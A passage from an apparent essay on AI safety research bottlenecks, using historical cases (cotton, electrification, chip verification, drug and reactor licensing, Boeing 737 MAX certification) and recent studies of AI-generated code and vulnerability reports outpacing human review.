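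Another possible reason for safety's small share is that a team getting 6% has too few researchers, or too few experiments worth running, to use more. In that case, the low figure would result from the shortage that premises 2 and 3 describe, and extra chips would do little good. The requests that OpenAI reportedly turned down suggest that its Superalignment team could have used more compute in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's figures can't show whether its safety teams could have used more, because they cover only the compute those teams received, not what they requested and didn't get.

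## How the scarce input moved in earlier technologies

If chips stop limiting AI safety work, something else will, and older industries give some idea of how that happens. In cotton, electricity and computing, a big improvement in one part of the work exposed a weakness in another. Only some of these cases fit the more specific pattern that the argument about AI safety depends on, in which checking becomes the scarce input once production is easy.

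### Parts that fall behind

The historian Thomas Hughes introduced the term "reverse salient" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. A salient is a forward bulge in a battle front. A reverse salient is a part of a technological system that has fallen behind the others and keeps the whole system from reaching its goal. It can be a machine, such as a motor, or an organisation. Later researchers applied the term to the gyroscopes that limited the accuracy of ballistic missiles and to the copyright bodies that held up the sale of music over mobile phones in Japan and Korea.

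Hughes distinguished a reverse salient from a bottleneck. A bottleneck limits output, but nobody has to fix it if output is already good enough. It becomes a reverse salient when people want more from the system than it can deliver. Whether a bottleneck is a reverse salient therefore depends on the goal, just as a shadow price depends on which output one measures.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why inventors work on one problem rather than another. He argued that an imbalance between two parts of a process directs engineers to a specific problem, whereas companies' constant desire to cut costs is too general to do so. Around 1900, tools made of a new "high-speed" steel could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing lathes couldn't take the strain, so manufacturers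 redesigned the lathes' frames, gears and controls over the next decade. Rosenberg called such chains "compulsive sequences", because nobody could get the full benefit of the first invention without making the second.

People are most likely to correct an imbalance when the penalty for ignoring it is obvious and those who notice it can do something about it. Every automotive engineer could see that a faster car needed better brakes. Rosenberg suggests that farming responded less because farmers weren't trained to solve the technical problems they met, and many of those problems had to wait for agricultural colleges and new specialists in genetics and soil chemistry. AI safety may resemble farming, because a company notices at once when a model is late but may never learn about a flaw it didn't test for.

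The lagging part doesn't always catch up. In the sixteenth century, armourers tried to keep pace with firearms by making thicker plate. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 reportedly weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

### Cotton: from weaving to spinning and back

John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord, which sped up weaving and let one person weave broad cloth that had taken two. One weaver already needed the yarn of several spinners, so faster weaving made yarn scarcer. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in about 1764, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton completed the spinning mule in 1779. In the usual account, these machines relieved a yarn shortage that had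 lasted about thirty years.

Spinning machines also created the opposite shortage, with too few weavers for the yarn. Edmund Cartwright later recalled that some Manchester men had predicted in 1784 that the new mills would spin more cotton than anyone could weave. He patented a power loom the next year, but it worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. It had about 100,000 twenty years later. In the meantime, manufacturers relieved the shortage by hiring more people to weave by hand. Handloom weavers earned good money in the 1790s, as one would expect of a scarce input, and there were more than 200,000 of them by the 1820s.

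Inventors were working on spinning before the flying shuttle could have caused much of a yarn shortage. In 1738, Lewis Paul patented a way of spinning with rollers that he had developed with John Wyatt. That was only five years after Kay patented the flying shuttle, and most cotton weavers didn't adopt the shuttle until the 1750s or later. Spinning took more labour than any other stage of making cloth, which was reason enough to mechanise it even without a shortage.

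The economist Robert Allen offers another explanation, based on wages. British labour was expensive relative to machinery, so a spinning jenny repaid its cost in England but would not have in France. Rosenberg adds strikes as a cause. Manchester cotton manufacturers asked Richard Roberts for a self-acting mule in 1825 because their skilled spinners had stopped work. The manufacturers lacked control over the labour they depended on, which is different from having too little of it.

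The shifts between shortages in spinning and weaving probably affected what people invented, but they weren't the only cause. Neither shortage had much to do with checking quality, since a weaver, for example, learns that yarn is bad when it snaps.

### Electricity: transmission, then factories

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which was economical only within about a mile of the generators. The reason is simple physics. If a line has resistance R and delivers power P at voltage V, the power it wastes as heat is approximately

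loss = P²R / V²

A power line loses a hundredth as much energy when it carries the same power at ten times the voltage. Edison couldn't easily raise the voltage of direct current for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Thicker copper wires would have reduced the resistance, but copper was expensive.

Hughes treats this as a classic reverse salient. After improving the generator, Edison's engineers tried storage batteries, different arrangements of generators, and a three-wire system that needed less copper, but none of these fully solved the problem. A different system, alternating current, solved it because a transformer can raise and lower the voltage cheaply. William Stanley demonstrated the system in Massachusetts in 1886, and by 1896 a power station at Niagara Falls was supplying Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. Solving the problem took about 14 years from the opening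 of Pearl Street. During that time, the scarce part moved again, because alternating current at first had no practical motor. Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888.

Factories took much longer to benefit. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

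In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed one half around 1920, almost forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors. Owners had good reasons to wait, since their old factories still worked and few architects or engineers knew how to design the new kind. The scarce inputs were suitable buildings and knowledge of how to use them, neither of which more electricity would have supplied.

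David's evidence is better than the evidence for the textile story in one way, because census figures show how much motor power factories had at different dates. But he looked at electrification partly to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, so he chose a case known for its delay.

### The software crisis

In October 1968, about fifty computer specialists met at a NATO-sponsored conference in Garmisch, Germany. Computers had become much more powerful, and many large software projects were late, over budget or full of errors. Some participants called this a "software crisis". Others disagreed, including Kenneth Kolence, who thought "crisis" was too emotional a word and pointed out that programmers had trouble with very large systems but not with payrolls or sorting.

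Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, gave the best-known explanation in his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*. He said programming was no problem when there were no computers, a mild problem when there were a few weak ones, and "an equally gigantic problem" once computers were gigantic. Better hardware had made people want programs that were impossible before, and their ambitions grew faster than their programming methods improved.

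Checking was a large part of software development. Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, recommended in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a project spend a third of its schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code and half on testing. On that schedule, a project would finish only 17% sooner if coding took no time.

Dijkstra thought the best way to relieve a shortage of checking was to write programs that needed less of it. He didn't think more testing was the answer, because tests can show that a program contains errors but can't show that it has none. He wanted programmers to limit themselves to structures they could understand and to build programs in a way that made their correctness easy to prove.

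The software crisis has no agreed end date. Better programming languages, ready-made software and automated tests helped, but programs kept getting bigger. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked on troubled projects, so it's hard to tell how common the trouble was.

### Chips that take longer to check than to design

Chip design shows the clearest historical shift from making to checking. In the late 1980s, engineers began using software that turned a written description of a circuit into an arrangement of components. They could also reuse blocks from earlier chips or buy them from other companies. These methods made large chips much faster to design, but engineers still had to check that all the blocks worked together.

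The difficulty grows quickly with size because a circuit with n bits of memory can be in 2^n states. Checking every state of a circuit with only 100 bits, at a billion states per second, would take about 40 trillion years. Engineers therefore simulate the situations they consider most important, generate others at random, and use mathematical proof for parts of the design. Mistakes can be expensive. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, and the company took a charge of $475 million to replace the chips.

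Siemens, which sells chip-design software, regularly surveys the industry with the Wilson Research Group. In recent surveys, verification has typically taken more than half of a project's time. Only 14% of the projects in the 2024 survey produced a chip that worked well enough the first time it was manufactured, down from 24% in 2022. About three quarters were behind schedule. Siemens benefits if customers believe verification is difficult, but it had the same incentive in both years, so that incentive is less likely to explain the decline.

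Relief has been only partial after more than thirty years, yet the industry kept making more complex chips throughout. Verification took up a growing share of the effort. Much of the verification work was computing time for simulations, so abundant compute helped, but engineers still had to decide what the chip was supposed to do and which situations to test.

### Code that outgrew its reviewers

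AI has now made software much easier to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

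Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The proposed changes also became larger, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Across the company, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap mostly with AI:

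| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number with written human comments rose by about two thirds, but the number that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had prevented few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught most of what people would have caught. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses some defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain, and they regard their results as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality.

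Human review became scarce at this company. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers. But the shortage didn't stop the company from doubling its output, because it let many changes through without a person checking them. The setting was also unusually favourable, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

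*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in public code from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Across 224 organisations, another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, and it fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a group whose work shows stronger signs of automation. Part of the fleet operators' gap comes from the people rather than the tools, since their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes. The gap between AI and other changes also disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor.

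### More code, few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software through more stages. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The effect of all the tools together shrank from one stage to the next:

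| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In the earlier worked example, where the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited compute would then raise output by only 26%.

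Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and launching products, which makes software an example of weak links. The evidence for review in particular is less clear, because by far the largest drop is between lines of code and commits, before a developer has asked anyone else to look at the work. Some of that drop may come from developers throwing away bad code, and some from AI writing longer code for the same job. Releases also vary in size, so their total content could have grown by more than the 30% increase in their number.

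Users may be scarce too. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and more reviewers would help only if the apps are poor.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

AI can also produce scientific ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes how the biochemist Anna Pertl used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was the reverse of the approach her laboratory had been considering.

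Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the drug's target for the drug. If they had not known enough to notice the error, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong question. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but limited it to the time and budget of a doctoral project, and the system found no workable hypothesis. So the system could do the first round of selection by itself, but it needed an expert to set the problem, and the surviving idea needed more laboratory work than a doctoral project allowed.

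This is one anecdote, but people who build these systems describe the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* adds that research groups have to choose among ideas long before the laboratory, because each simulation or round of debate between AI agents costs money.

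Anton Sinitskiy, a computational chemist whom Infobae also cites, says validation is the bottleneck because a machine can propose anything but testing is still slow. People who can judge those proposals may also become scarcer, since students have fewer chances to learn how by doing the work themselves.

A backlog of untested ideas matters if good ideas are waiting or if scientists can't tell which ones are good. If AI adds a hundred poor ideas to a list of ten good ones, the backlog grows elevenfold, but a laboratory that can identify the poor ideas loses nothing by ignoring them. None of these accounts measures how often either happens.

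### Software flaws found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about fifty partners used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a sudden change in what limits security, from finding flaws to verifying them, reporting them and repairing the software.

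For open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, six outside firms reproduce the suspected flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports. The maintainers then have to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The project's public dashboard shows how the queue has grown. On 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 known to be repaired, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November it listed 5,087 reported and 629 repaired (Anthropic, 2026). Net of corrections, that is about 21 new reports and 3 repairs a day. The share known to be repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws not known to be repaired tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

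About 28,000 more suspected flaws had not reached an outside firm or a maintainer, and Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. The outside firms had found 94% of the flaws they reviewed to be real. Faster review would produce more reports, but if maintainers are already overloaded, software would not become much safer. Review is the scarce input for reporting flaws, but fixing them is limited at least partly by maintainers' time.

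These figures have problems. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), some totals fell between October and November because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with the project's detailed records around September and found 421 repairs on the dashboard and 202 in the records. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but the lower ratings came from the maintainers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

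Some of the unrepaired flaws may therefore be minor, and maintainers may be right to leave them. Some repairs also go unrecorded, but six of every seven would have to be missing from the records for the true rate to be twenty-one a day rather than three.

Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic's customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff, knew their code and needed nobody's permission to change it. This suggests that the open-source delay depends as much on who maintains the software as on how hard repairs are to check.

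### Where checking became the scarce input

| Case | What became plentiful | What became scarce | Time to relief | Was it checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | Weaving capacity | Yarn | About 30 years | No |
| Spinning machines | Yarn | Weaving | About 50 years for power looms | No |
| Electric supply | Generated power | Cheap transmission | About 14 years | No |
| Electric factories | Electric power | Suitable factories and know-how | About 40 years | No |
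| Software crisis | Computing power | Reliable large programs | No clear end | Partly |
| Chip design | Circuit designs | Verification | Over 30 years, still partial | Yes |
| AI pull requests | Proposed changes | Human review | Months, mostly by using AI review | Yes |
| AI code and releases | Code | Later human work, perhaps users | Continuing | Unclear |
| AI in science | Hypotheses | Experiments and expert judgement | Continuing | Mostly |
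| Glasswing | Suspected flaws | Review and repair | Continuing | Partly |

Checking became the scarce input mainly in technologies whose product was information. Ordinary use reveals many faults in physical goods, since bad yarn snaps and an undersized cable gets hot. But a wrong hypothesis or a faulty circuit design can look like a good one until somebody tests it. AI models are also information products, so chips and software are better precedents for AI safety than cotton or electricity.

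The cases also differ in whether producers waited for the checks. Chip companies spend months on verification because a faulty chip means another expensive round of manufacturing, even when they don't need the official approval that reactors, medicines and aircraft require. The company that He and colleagues studied could easily reverse a bad change, so it had less reason to wait. A shortage of checkers slows production most when the producer suffers from its own mistakes and can't easily undo them.

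### Forgotten expansions

Histories of technology probably overstate how common bottlenecks are, because bottlenecks make good stories and people rarely write about technologies that expanded smoothly. As an invented example, if 20 of 100 rapid expansions ran into a serious bottleneck, and historians wrote about 90% of those but only 10% of the smooth ones, a reader would find 18 expansions with a bottleneck and 8 without. Bottlenecks would seem to occur in 69% of expansions instead of 20%. Rosenberg acknowledged that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

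The times to relief have a similar problem, because they exist only for shortages that someone eventually relieved. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* treats the high failure rate of innovating firms as a central fact about invention, so many attempts to fix a lagging part must have failed and left little trace. The armourers are an exception because their failures ended up in museums.

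People tend to forget when checking expands without a crisis, and software may be an example. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) counts how often new software packages released updates in their first year. Packages from 2014 averaged 6 releases, those from 2019 averaged 10, and those created after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 averaged 13. Most of the increase came before modern AI coding tools. One likely cause is the spread of services that automatically test each change to a program. If so, checking expanded along with production for years.

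A fairer test would choose technologies before knowing how they turned out and measure every stage of each. Demirer and colleagues measured every stage for software, from lines of code to releases, but they didn't choose software before knowing how it had turned out. They also warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere, since software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

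## When testing and approval set the pace: reactors, medicines and aircraft

The maker of a reactor, a medicine or an airliner has to wait for a government's permission, whereas a software company can skip a review and repair the damage later. Premise 4, that development must wait for safety work, therefore holds by law in these three industries, so a shortage of testers should slow development there. It does, but an understaffed regulator can also check less carefully or let the manufacturer do the checking.

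### Reactors: seven times the cases

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. American utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968, according to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600%. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year to over 18 months.

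Each member of staff therefore had nearly five times as many cases in 1970 as in 1965 (7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 4.7). If the staff had kept working at the same pace, permits would have taken nearly five years. This calculation is rough because the caseload includes inspections, which may have needed less time, but it suggests that each person got through much more work, either by becoming more efficient or by giving each case less attention.

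The applications were also getting harder to review. Utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts when operating experience was limited to plants of around 200 megawatts or less. Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey, was ordered in 1963 and began operating in 1969. In those six years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants.

Utilities complained about the delays, and one executive compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition. But an extra six months would have lengthened a six-year project like Oyster Creek by less than a tenth. Licensing probably doesn't explain the drop in orders in 1968 either. Nuclear plants made up 47% of the generating capacity that utilities bought that year and 49% the year before, so utilities seem to have been buying less capacity of all kinds.

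The AEC also lacked evidence, which extra reviewers couldn't supply. In the late 1960s, its experts realised that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on an emergency cooling system that nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC had been planning a reactor for such tests since the early 1960s, but weak management, a design change and lack of money kept delaying it. The AEC had diverted some of the money to a new type of reactor, despite complaints from its regulatory staff.

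Preliminary tests in 1970 and 1971 used an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was too different from a real reactor for the result to be conclusive, but the engineers' methods had not predicted it.

The AEC did not want the problem to hold up licences. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. A regulator that lacks evidence can sometimes demand a wider safety margin instead of waiting, and then the shortage of evidence reduces output rather than causing a delay. The AEC then held 135 days of hearings on the cooling systems, which produced over 22,000 pages of transcripts and a few small but important changes to the rules.

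The law didn't always make developers wait, even when there were serious doubts about safety. In 1956, the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety reported that it didn't have enough information to say whether a proposed reactor near Detroit could operate without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin anyway, under a "conditional" permit that left the safety questions for the operating licence. One commissioner explained that waiting for the evidence might delay a very important programme.

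After that dispute, congressional staff considered whether a separate agency should regulate reactors. They advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Congress created the NRC in 1974, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024).

A regulator that waits for applications before hiring reviewers will be late, but hiring in advance is also risky because the new staff may end up with nothing to review. In the early 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two thirds to prepare for a surge in new applications, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The surge never came, and the agency shrank again.

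### Medicines: companies pay for the reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, took an average of 31.3 months to approve a new drug application between 1985 and 1992. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The average for 1993 to 1996 was 20.8 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. Approval times had improved little before the law, so the drop of a third is good evidence that the law sped up approvals.

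GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, covers a longer period of the programme. The FDA's review staff grew from the equivalent of about 1,300 full-time employees in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs, those without a significant advantage over existing treatments, fell from 27 months to 14. By then, the fees covered about half the cost of reviews.

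The law brought deadlines as well as more staff. According to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, the industry supported the fees on condition that the FDA spend them only on reviews and commit to targets for review times. When GAO examined the FDA's reviews again in 2020, it found that these targets largely determined how long an initial review took. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the deadlines and how much from the extra reviewers, without whom the FDA could hardly have met the deadlines.

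The median approval time for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. The median for biologics, which are medicines made from living sources, moved between 12 and 32 months with no clear trend, partly because there were few applications.

The law also put pressure on other parts of the FDA, with foods and medical devices receiving a smaller share of its budget. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, it shortened the deadlines and required reviewers to hold more meetings with companies while drugs were still in development. GAO thought the extra work might be one reason reviewers were getting less training and leaving more often. Because companies submitted fewer applications than expected, the fees from 1998 to 2002 brought in about $57 million less than the FDA had estimated.

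People still disagree about whether faster approval made medicines less safe. One measure is the share of approved drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons:

| Years of approval | Share later withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1985–1992, before the fees | 3.10% |
| 1993–2000, after the fees | 3.47% |
| 1993–1996 only | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 only | 5.34% |

The withdrawal rate more than tripled after 1996, but it had been lowest in the first four years of the fee programme, and over the full eight years it was only slightly higher than before. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support any conclusion. Some of the withdrawn drugs had side effects too rare to appear in clinical trials, so a longer review of the trial data wouldn't have found them. But people had been taking the newest drugs for only a year or two, and more problems might have emerged later.

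Better data might have settled the question. GAO's *FDA User Fees* recommended that Congress require regular reports on withdrawals and on problems found after approval, with comparable figures for earlier years. Congress did not add the requirement when it renewed the law in 1997.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) reported that the programme was generally considered a success, although critics still worried that the regulator depended on the industry for its money. Congress has now renewed the law six times.

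### Aircraft: the manufacturer checks its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, because it has few staff and those employees know the product best. Under a programme that began in 2005, large manufacturers choose and manage these employees themselves. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

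The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. An FAA office of 45 people, including 24 engineers, oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the regulator. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

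The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

A technical review commissioned by the FAA concluded that the office overseeing Boeing might not have had enough engineers, or enough experienced ones. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff to review, but later passed them to Boeing. The reviewers thought FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details.

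But the specialists also needed information that Boeing didn't give them. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and didn't report it, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had experienced undue pressure.

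In some other cases, FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. More engineers would have helped little if Boeing withheld its test results and managers ignored the engineers' advice. Several inputs may have limited the FAA's oversight at once, as with the evaluation team that has five people and five logins.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. A separate inquiry by the Transportation Secretary's special committee was more favorable to the system. The special committee asked a range of experts whether the aircraft would have been safer if the FAA had treated it as an entirely new design rather than a modified 737, and they all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the 737 MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The special committee also warned that radical changes to delegation could endanger aviation's very good safety record, as quoted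 in FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers were already doing most of the certification work.

With delegation, Boeing didn't have to wait for the FAA's small staff to do every check. But after the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft, and U.S. airlines couldn't fly it again for about 20 months. In September 2020 a Senate committee took up a bill to strengthen oversight of certification, as Good Morning America reported, and Congress passed a reform law that December.

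Governments would face the same difficulty if they licensed AI models as they license aircraft, because the people who know most about a model usually work for its developer.

### Drug discovery: more tests or better ones

Quicker approval did not make new drugs cheaper to find. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about 99%. The decline continued after the FDA began approving drugs faster. The ten months saved at approval matter to patients, but they are a small part of a process that often takes more than ten years.

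Meanwhile, the tools had improved enormously. Jack Scannell and three colleagues listed some of the gains in a 2012 review. Over the 1980s and 1990s, a new way of making molecules let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many per year. The cost of testing large collections of molecules against a biological target had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

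Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that all this testing produced so little because the number of tests matters much less than their predictive validity, which is how well the results predict what will happen in patients. They measure it with a correlation coefficient, ρ (rho). A test with a ρ of 1 ranks drug candidates exactly as patients' results would, while one with a ρ of 0 is no better than chance.

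A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Both the test scores and the true benefit to patients follow a bell curve, and the company measures each in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected true benefit of the winner is

ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest score among N candidates. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000, because even a much larger group rarely contains a much more extreme score.

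| Candidates tested | True benefit if ρ = 0.5 | True benefit if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

A company that screens 1,000 candidates with a test of ρ = 0.5 can raise its expected result from 1.62 to 1.93 by screening 10,000 instead. Raising ρ to 0.6 and still screening 1,000 would give a slightly better result, 1.94.

Whether to improve the test or test more candidates depends on how good the test already is. If ρ is 0.9, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected benefit from 2.92 to 3.47, while a perfect test of the original 1,000 would raise it only to 3.24. In this example, improving the test raises the expected benefit more when ρ starts below about 0.53, and testing more candidates does so above that.

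Scannell and Bosley use a more demanding measure, the share of chosen candidates that would eventually succeed. They find that when successes are rare, adding 0.1 to ρ often improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. Many researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice, and they usually cannot measure it.

Several mediocre tests in a row don't necessarily make up for the lack of a good one. One of their calculations assumes that a tenth of candidates are good and that each test passes the top-scoring tenth. For each good candidate it finds, a company then has to screen about 14 with a single test at ρ = 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. An additional test can even make the final selection worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and predicts results in patients poorly.

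Some researchers suspect that drug research has been losing its best tests. A laboratory model that predicts patients' results well soon leads to a good treatment, and drug developers move on to diseases for which no such model exists. They keep using poor models because they have nothing better. Companies also find it easier to measure and reward the number of tests than their quality.

This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has shown that the average quality of tests fell. Measuring ρ precisely would require giving large numbers of untested drugs to patients. One other explanation is that a new drug has to compete with all the good ones already on the market, many of them now cheap, so fewer discoveries are worth pursuing. Approvals picked up from about 2012, which the two researchers attribute to better models of some cancers and rare diseases.

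Even if the historical explanation is wrong, the mathematics still applies to any search for rare successes with an imperfect test. Although a regulator can clear a backlog by hiring more reviewers, a company can't fix a misleading test by running it more often. The AEC's 9-inch core had the same weakness, since engineers would have learned little about a core sixteen times as long from a thousand more runs. Extra compute lets AI safety researchers run an existing test more often, but it can't by itself make the test better at predicting what a model will do in real use.

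### Boilers and cars: decades without compulsory tests

Steam boilers and cars spread without similar approval. Robert Fulton began a commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after many boilers had exploded, but the law was weak. Forty-five years after Fulton's service began, an 1852 law created a corps of federal inspectors and required them to pressure-test the boilers of passenger steamboats.

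Most places took longer to require inspections of boilers on land. Insurers inspected some of them because they had to pay for explosions. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state adopted detailed boiler rules two years later.

The number of cars registered in the United States grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 23 million in 1930. Congress didn't authorise national safety standards for them until 1966, when about 50,000 people were dying on American roads each year. Even now, American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government checks some of them after they go on sale.

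A shortage of safety testers could not have delayed either technology, because nobody had to wait for them. Inadequate testing led to deaths and injuries instead, though many accidents had other causes, such as drunk drivers, bad roads and careless boiler operators.

Safety also improved without compulsory approval. American road deaths per mile driven fell by about three quarters between the early 1920s and 1966, as roads, brakes and driver training got better. Engineers could learn from car accidents because they were frequent, visible and individually small. The same approach would have been much less acceptable for nuclear reactors, where a single failure could contaminate a large area.

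### Delay, cheaper checks or accidents

A shortage of testing capacity could delay a technology that legally needed approval. Such shortages added about six months to reactor permitting, and drug approvals became ten months faster after Congress paid for more reviewers. If the law didn't require approval, companies went ahead despite the shortage, and the public bore more of the risk.

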